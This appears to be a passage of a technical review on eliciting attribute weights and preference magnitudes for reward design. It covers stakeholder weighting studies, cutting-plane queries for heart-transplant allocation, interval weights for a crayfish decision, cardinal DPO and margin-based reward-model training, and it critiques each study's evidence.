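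Eleven stakeholders gave weights, with two people who shared responsibility answering together. One stakeholder declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying that long experience in the field made it hard to give general preferences about the attributes. Another gave energy diversity a weight of zero because more varied technology would require more staff. That answer mixes a value with a forecast about staffing, and the analysis already counted staffing as a separate attribute.

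The stakeholders also largely rejected adding up weighted scores. When the researchers described hypothetical energy systems, most people didn't accept that a very good result on one objective could fully make up for a very bad one on another. So the researchers switched to a formula that penalizes uneven results. With two equally weighted objectives, a system that gets the top score of 1 on one and 0 on the other would receive 0.5 from a weighted sum, but only 0.03 from their formula. A system with 0.5 on both would receive 0.5 from either method.

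This matters because most reward functions are weighted sums. A designer could elicit swing weights carefully and still get a reward that people would reject, because the weights cannot represent people's dislike of extreme results.

Case studies like this one can show whether busy people are able to complete a procedure and what they object to. They rarely include a second session weeks later or a control group that sets weights by another method, so they usually can't show that structured weights are more stable or more accurate than numbers picked by trial and error.

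### From goals to reward weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a structured procedure specifically for reinforcement learning. Knox also led the audit of driving rewards, and the framework is partly a response to the problems found in that audit.

**Finding the outcomes.** The designer lists the goals of the task and asks why each one matters until she reaches goals that matter for their own sake. For a car, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time", and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimize cost". She then finds a way to measure each one, such as trip time in seconds. A good measure can be hard to find. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure for collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would also score badly on it.

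**Removing duplicates.** The designer draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which others, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set of outcomes that covers everything she cares about. An outcome is covered if the reward includes it or if all its causes are covered. If jolts and rain are the only causes of parcel damage, the reward could include jolts and exposure to rain and leave out damage. But if the diagram omits a cause, such as the robot dropping parcels at the door, the reward won't reflect damage from that cause.

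**Setting the weights.** The designer answers a series of comparisons, each of which rules out some of the possible weights. For the delivery robot's three swings, it could work like this:

1. The program starts with every set of three weights that adds up to 1.
2. It finds a point in the middle, which at first is one third for each.
3. It invents two results that would be equally good under those weights. Result A has the best delay and the worst damage, result B has the reverse, and energy use is the same.
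4. The designer prefers A. Her weight for delay must therefore be at least as large as her weight for damage, and the program discards all other sets of weights, which is half of them.
5. The program finds the middle of what remains and asks a new question, and continues until the remaining weights are nearly the same.

Cutting-plane queries are named for the way each answer, when there are several attributes, cuts the space of possible weights along a flat surface. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and only slowly with the required precision. Like comparisons between bundles of outcomes, these queries reveal magnitudes without asking people for a number.

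Each question the program asks divides the weights that are still possible, so either answer leaves some of them, and the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage of never asking the same question twice. But it comes from the choice of questions, so a designer who answered every question by flipping a coin would also finish with conflict-free answers and a precise set of weights.

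The guarantee therefore hides inconsistency. As the estimate improves, the questions get closer to the designer's indifference point, where people in the kidney retests changed their answers most. A single wrong answer can also skew the estimate. Suppose the designer's true weights are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, but she misreads the first question and picks B. The program permanently discards her true weights. Her later answers, even if all correct, will probably push the estimate toward equal weights for delay and damage. One damaged parcel in a thousand would then count as much as about 2 minutes of average delay, instead of 1.2, and no contradiction would reveal the mistake.

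Shi and Knox report no experiment with people, so nobody knows how often such mistakes would occur with their framework. Repeating a few questions at the end, with the options in a different order, would be an easy way to find out.

### Heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues did try cutting-plane queries on people. They wanted weights for a program that decides which patient receives each donated heart.

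Zilberstein and colleagues asked people what the allocation system should achieve, then used an algorithm to find the rule that best achieves it. They argue that earlier studies elicited the wrong kind of judgment, because choosing between two patients, as in the kidney studies, or between patient characteristics, as in the US exercises, is a judgment about how to run the system. Their approach makes sense because someone can care a great deal about saving lives without knowing which priority rule saves the most.

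Participants compared two sets of hypothetical national results and chose one or answered "too close to call". Each set listed six outcomes: life years gained per donated heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a heart within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the average distance a heart travels. In one pair, the second set had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants for patients from poor communities, among other differences.

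The algorithm starts with a phase of up to 30 cutting-plane queries like those in Shi and Knox's framework. If the remaining weights are close enough together, it stops. Otherwise it moves to a second phase, because cutting can stall before reaching the desired precision.

The second phase turns the search for weights into a search for a favorite. Suppose someone's weights for two outcomes are 0.8 and 0.6, and we consider only results whose squared scores add up to 1. A result of (0.8, 0.6) is worth 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 to her, while (1, 0) is worth 0.8 and (0.6, 0.8) is worth 0.96. Her favorite is always the result with the same proportions as her weights, so finding it reveals them. The program does this by elimination:

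1. It generates millions of candidate results and removes those that her earlier answers rule out as favorites.
2. It draws a small random sample of the rest, and she ranks the sample by comparing two results at a time.
3. It removes every candidate that could not beat the top result in the sample under any weights that fit her answers.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only a few candidates remain, and she picks the best of those.

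If the respondent makes no mistakes, the final weights are guaranteed to be within a distance of 0.05 from her true weights, after each list of weights is scaled to length 1. In simulations with error-free answers, elimination alone needed over 100 questions at high precision, while the two phases together needed about as few questions as the efficient method by Ge and colleagues.

**Noisy answers.** Zilberstein and colleagues also simulated people who misjudge the difference between two results. Their method had about 30% less error than Ge and colleagues' method, which is a good reason to prefer it for real people. But its promised precision doesn't apply to such people. With misjudgments of up to 0.1, the error could approach 0.35, seven times the target of 0.05. If a person cares equally about two outcomes and not at all about the others, an error of 0.05 could change the ratio of those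 two weights from 1 to about 1.1, and an error of 0.35 could make it more than 2.

Twenty-six real participants finished, after 40 questions on average and 74 at most. Another 22 quit, typically after about eight. Those who finished came from academic communities, and over half had doctorates, so their weights are poor evidence of what patients or the public want.

Each person then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. Their estimated weights predicted 76% of these answers, or 80% excluding "too close to call" responses. The wrong predictions could come from imprecise weights, from values that don't combine additively, or from people who would have answered differently the next day. Some of the random pairs must have been easy, so it would help to know how well equal weights predict the same answers.

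**Language models as predictors.** Half of the participants had written explanations for some of their choices. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models each person's earlier answers and explanations and asked them to predict the ten final answers. The table shows the percentage the models got right, with and without the person's estimated weights.

| Predictor | Answers and explanations | With estimated weights added |
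|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6 | 72.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8 | 78.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1 | 79.2 |
| Weighted sum, no language model | – | 82.3 |

The weighted sum did best, which suggests that it captures most of what can be predicted about these choices. But it beat the best language model by only four answers out of 130, and two of the three models were small, so a stronger model might do better. The result seems to conflict with the German study, where stakeholders rejected weighted sums, possibly because the German researchers asked directly whether one objective could make up for another, while random pairs rarely test extreme cases.

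Zilberstein and colleagues assume a weighted sum for a practical reason. They prove that if people's values could take any form in which more of a good outcome is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best result for even two people could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

**The resulting policy.** The average weight was 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for waiting-list survival, and between 0.04 and 0.12 for each of the other four outcomes. The life-year scale ran from 5 to 22 and the survival scale from 50% to 100%, so one more life year per heart was worth about 4 percentage points of waiting-list survival. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation program to maximize the weighted sum and tested it in a simulation based on real patients and donors from April to December 2019. The table compares the program with current US policy, a simple rule that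 gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years, and the best allocation possible with knowledge of the future.

| | Current policy | Most life years | Trained program | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
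| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Weighted sum | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible sum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The program beat current policy on every measure except distance. Most of the gain in the weighted sum came from life years, and the simple rule achieved nearly all of that gain without using elicited weights. The weights mattered mainly for fairness, since the program gave up about 0.1 life years per heart and raised transplant rates for both disadvantaged groups.

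The headline figures of 0.95 and 0.66 are less meaningful than they look because they are ratios on a scale with an arbitrary zero. If the survival scale started at 0% instead of 50% and each percentage point kept its value, every policy's sum would rise by 0.28. The policies would then score 0.97 and 0.79, although nobody's preferences had changed. The trained program closes 84% of the gap between current policy and perfect foresight, and the simple rule closes 77%. These percentages don't depend on where the scale's zero is set.

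The weighted sum also can't test the weights, since the program was trained on the same weights used to score it. If the participants had overstated the importance of life years, the program would have given life years too much priority and still scored close to 0.95. A better test would be to show people the results of the policies, without labels, and ask which they prefer.

### Weights as ranges

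All the procedures so far produce one number per attribute, even when the person is unsure. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, let an expert give ranges instead. The decision was what to do about an invasive crayfish found in a Swedish river. The six options included doing nothing, trapping the animals, and draining the water and applying a biocide. The four attributes were harm to other species, how long the harm would last, feasibility and cost, each on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

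The researchers started from a realistic plan and made it worse in one way at a time, whereas ordinary swing weighting would have asked the expert to imagine plans that were terrible in every respect but one, which is unnatural. The expert judged the version with poor feasibility to be the worst, and then compared the other versions with gambles. He preferred the version with more harm to other species over a gamble with a 40% chance of the original plan and a 60% chance of the worst version. When the chance of the original plan rose to 65%, he preferred the gamble. If the worst version is worth 0 and the original is worth 1, the version with more harm to other species is therefore worth between 0.40 and 0.65. The expert didn't have to give an exact value.

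Combining his answers gives a range for each weight:

| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Harm to other species | 0.25–0.39 |
| Duration of harm | 0.26–0.36 |
| Feasibility | 0.30–0.39 |
| Cost | 0.01–0.04 |

The ranges show that a step on the cost scale matters much less than a step on any of the others, but they don't settle which of the first three attributes matters most. Even with this uncertainty, the researchers could narrow the options by calculating the best and worst expected value of each one across all the weights and all plausible estimates of the facts. They ruled out the biocide, raising the water's pH, and dredging. Three options remained: doing nothing, trapping, and draining the water and removing the crayfish by hand.

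The researchers took the expert through the procedure twice, which few case studies do. But they changed some of the levels between rounds and published only the second set of weights, so readers can't tell how much his weights changed. They report that the overall conclusions stayed the same. The expert was Edsman, one of the three researchers, so he probably understood the method better than most people would. Even so, he found the gambles difficult, and the researchers recommend using a facilitator. They asked only the minimum number of questions and acknowledge that checking his answers for consistency would require more.

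Training needs a single number for each weight, but a reward designer can still use ranges. She could train the robot with weights from the middle of each range, train it again with weights from the extremes, and compare the routes it takes. She needs a more precise answer only if the routes differ noticeably, and in that case she knows which trade-off to think about further.

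## Training experiments with stated magnitudes

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons alone can be insufficient, also ran the most direct test of whether numeric value judgments lead to a better model than plain choices do.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. The labelers judged over 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each pair, a labeler put the better response on top and entered the most she would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Labelers said this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. For some of the labels, Whitfill and Slocum replaced money with a relative scale, giving one reference improvement a value of 1 and asking for other values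 relative to it.

The labelers' payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum argue that hypothetical and real payments are usually similar, although the review they cite found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 1.35. They also propose dividing each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, but this wouldn't correct an overstatement that varies with the kind of improvement.

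The paper reports no retest, and only one person labeled each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, the labelers' "congruence" was about 67%. If that means choosing the same response, choosing at random would give 50%. Labelers earned bonuses for congruence, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say.

In one published example, a labeler put a high value (6.34) on a list of data structures over a response that read only "#NAME?". That is a spreadsheet error message, so software probably corrupted the original response. The value is sensible, but a model can't learn much about good answers from this pair.

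### From picking the winner to predicting the amount

Direct preference optimization (DPO) scores a response by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. The gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. Ordinary DPO minimizes

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−gap))

which falls as the gap grows, whatever the pair is about. Whitfill and Slocum's version, cardinal DPO, instead minimizes

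loss = (gap − stated amount)²

Suppose a labeler valued fixing a medical error at 5 and fixing a spelling mistake at 0.2, and the gap is currently 1 for both pairs. Ordinary DPO widens both gaps with equal force. Cardinal DPO widens the medical gap and narrows the spelling gap a fifth as strongly.

As a check on the labels, Whitfill and Slocum compared both methods' gaps with stated amounts held out from training. Cardinal DPO's squared error was 56% smaller than ordinary DPO's, which they take as evidence that the amounts contain real information. The evidence is weaker than the 56% suggests. If ordinary DPO's gaps had the same average and spread as the amounts but were unrelated to them, predicting the average amount for every pair would give a 50% smaller error without using any information about individual pairs.

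### A choice between two models

The first experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole. Labelers chose the better answer to each prompt and stated an amount. The researchers then applied each method to these judgments to select a model, and compared the selection with the labeler's own preference between the models.

Suppose a labeler would pay $4 for Model 1's answer to one prompt and $1 each for Model 2's answers to the other two. Ordinary DPO favors Model 2 because it wins two of the three prompts, while Cardinal DPO favors Model 1 because it wins by $4 to $2.

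Cardinal DPO favored the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. They disagreed in 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 44 times and ordinary DPO 16 times. These counts overlap, apparently because labelers liked the two models equally in 12 cases and either decision counted as right. In the other 36 cases, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times.

This result is the best evidence that stated amounts contain usable magnitudes. If all the amounts were equal, both methods would favor the model that won more prompts, so the advantage must come from differences in the amounts. But labelers may have added up their own numbers before judging the models. If so, the result would show only that they were consistent, like the students who priced keyboards, and not that their amounts were valid. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded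 the one with promising results, which probably makes the advantage look larger than it is.

### Training with error-free amounts

The second experiment trained a real language model, Mistral-7B, on simulated labels. An AI scorer rated both responses in each pair. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between the two ratings, while ordinary DPO received only which response scored higher. The same scorer then graded the trained models' answers. Cardinal DPO's improvement over the starting model was 50% larger than ordinary DPO's, and it had improved more after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO had after 14,000.

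The result shows that accurate magnitudes would be valuable. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as much of it. The step counts support a figure closer to a seventh, and only if the labels contain no errors. The simulation also put ordinary DPO at a disadvantage. The Bradley–Terry model infers magnitudes from variation in choices, which a scorer that never makes mistakes removes.

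Success with simulated labels may not carry over to people. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged robot on choices made either by people or by an error-free program. The results were similar early in training. Later, the robot that learned to stand from the program's choices got 96% as much reward as one trained directly on the true reward, while the robot that learned from people's choices got 61%.

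### Training with people's amounts

The third experiment repeated the training with the five labelers' real answers. The first five rows of the table show how often the model gave the labeler's preferred response the higher score.

| Measure (%) | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All test pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0 | 49.0 |
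| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Cardinal DPO did better on the pairs that labelers valued highly, as it was designed to. The gain was smaller according to Claude's judgments of importance, which are a more independent test. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods differed by at most 0.4 points.

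This is weak evidence. Random guessing would score 50% on the first row, so neither model learned much about which response people prefer. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the win rates correspond to roughly 19 and 30 wins, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error for this experiment.

The results also depend heavily on β, a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. The table uses β = 0.1. At 0.01, cardinal DPO favored the preferred response in 65% of pairs and ordinary DPO in 50%. At 0.25, both favored it in only 34%, which is far below chance and suggests a problem with the training or the test. However, cardinal DPO did at least as well as ordinary DPO at every setting, and Whitfill and Slocum didn't choose the most favorable setting for their main table.

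The two methods differ in their formulas as well as their labels, so the formula alone might explain some of the gain. A simple control would keep the winners but shuffle the amounts among pairs. If cardinal DPO still did better, the amounts wouldn't be the reason.

### One bad label in ten

Even very noisy amounts can help if the errors are random. Suppose fixing a medical error is worth 5, fixing a spelling mistake is worth 1, and each stated amount has a random error with a standard deviation of 4. With one label of each kind, the spelling fix gets the higher amount 24% of the time. With 100 of each, the averages have standard errors of 0.4 and will almost never be in the wrong order. If labelers instead chose between the corrected and uncorrected responses, and 99% chose the corrected one for both kinds of error, collecting more choices would never reveal the difference in value.

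Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, and neither do extreme ones. If a model trained to minimize squared error can't distinguish ten similar pairs, it learns the average of their ten amounts. When the correct amount is 2 and nine of the ten labels are right, the one wrong label still moves the average away from 2, and a more extreme label moves it further.

| Tenth label | Average | Average, with amounts capped at ±5 | Median |
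|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 200 (missing decimal point) | 21.8 | 2.3 | 2 |
| −20 (wrong response on top, and an extra zero) | −0.2 | 1.3 | 2 |

In the last row, one mistake makes the model score the worse response slightly higher than the better one. If the labels recorded only which response was better, nine correct labels out of ten would give a Bradley–Terry gap of 2.2 in favor of the better response.

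An extreme amount can also distort a labeler's other answers. If 99 of her amounts have a standard deviation of 1 and the hundredth is 100 too high, her overall standard deviation rises to about 10, and dividing by it shrinks her other amounts about tenfold. Whitfill and Slocum's standardized amounts include few extreme values, so this may not have been a serious problem for them. A developer can protect against it by capping amounts or by training on absolute error, which moves the model's predictions toward the median.

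### Margins from strength labels

Developers had already tried cruder magnitudes. *Llama 2* (2023) tested two versions of the margin described earlier, which requires a larger score gap when a labeler reports a stronger preference. The small margin ran from 0 for "negligibly better or unsure" to 1 for "significantly better", and the large one ran from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with the labeler's choice.

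| Labeler's rating | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains from using margins are small, and the large margin made the model slightly worse on near-ties. Margins also pushed the scores toward two extremes, which can cause problems in reinforcement learning. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 and collected more ranking information by having people edit some of the preferred responses to create a third, better response.

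*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared the margin with a simpler method that multiplies a pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counts three times. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response, the model trained with the multiplier scored 92.7, while those trained with the margin and with ordinary training both scored 91.5. With DPO, the same three approaches produced language models that scored 52.9, 52.6 and 52.8 on Arena-Hard, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. All three scored below the starting model's 55.7. Nvidia still used the multiplier for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

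The multiplier changes how much each pair influences training, but not the reward gap that fits the labels best. If labelers choose the medical fix 99% of the time in one pair and the spelling fix 99% of the time in another, the best-fitting gap is 4.6 for both, even when every medical label counts three times.

Most of these tests count how often a reward model picks the preferred response, so they can't show whether it learned the right magnitudes. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found that this count can be misleading. The study collected labels for which of two preferences is stronger, then used the model's current score gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. One way of selecting the pairs beat the nearest alternative by about 8 percentage points in picking preferred responses, but another led to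 better written answers and to gaps that matched the reference scores more closely. The margins also had to be capped, because training became unstable without a cap. All the labels came from AI models, so the study doesn't show whether people can make these comparisons reliably.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) presents the newest method, which subtracts a margin based on the strength label and divides the result by an estimate of how uncertain judgments about that prompt are. The most successful version, which also adjusts for response length, won 65% to 68% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, as judged by a reward model. Because that version makes three changes at once, its win rate doesn't show how much the strength labels contributed.

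### Strength from response times and agreement

Other researchers try to infer strength without asking for it. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological model in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. The greater the difference in value, the sooner this happens. In suitable units, the model implies

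value gap = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / average decision time

If the gap is 2, 98.2% of choices go to A and the average response time is 0.48. If the gap is 4, the share rises to 99.97%, but the average response time falls by about half, to 0.25. Response times are therefore most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found.

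Sawarni and colleagues' method greatly reduced errors in the learned rewards, but all the response times were simulated, even in a test with real prompts and images. Real response times also include reading time, which is longer for long answers.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of AI responses. They trained reward models on pairs ranked by strength of preference, using three signals of strength, and compared the models' RewardBench 2 scores with those from ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Response times didn't improve scores, perhaps because people also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Labelers' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" preference added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four people added 3.0 points.

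The model trained with agreement as the signal performed as well as one trained the ordinary way, using about 30% fewer pairs. A developer who now buys one label per pair wouldn't save money, because measuring agreement requires several labels per pair. Like choice shares, agreement may mainly reflect how easy a difference is to see.

### Keeping only the labels people agree on

A developer could also discard the pairs that people disagree about. *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. Agreement (weighted kappa) rose from 0.49 to 0.84. Removing disagreement always raises agreement, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels train better models.

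Metcalf and colleagues had 50 people judge each of 200 pairs of clips of a simulated robot, then trained the robot on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
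| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Randomly selected pairs beat the highest-agreement pairs on two tasks, and the difference on the third was within the normal variation between runs. One likely reason is that people agree most about obvious differences, while close calls show more about how much each aspect of the movement matters. The test covered only the first round of feedback, when the robot was moving almost at random. Each label was the majority choice of 50 people, so even the disputed pairs had fairly dependable labels. Filtering might help more in an ordinary dataset with one or two labels per pair.

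*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on making chatbots more engaging, likewise found that labels with lower agreement were still useful for training. Agreement mattered more for testing. The trained reward models looked barely better than untrained ones when tested against one random person's label per pair, but clearly better on pairs where all three reviewers agreed. A developer who tests a model on single noisy labels could therefore miss a real improvement.
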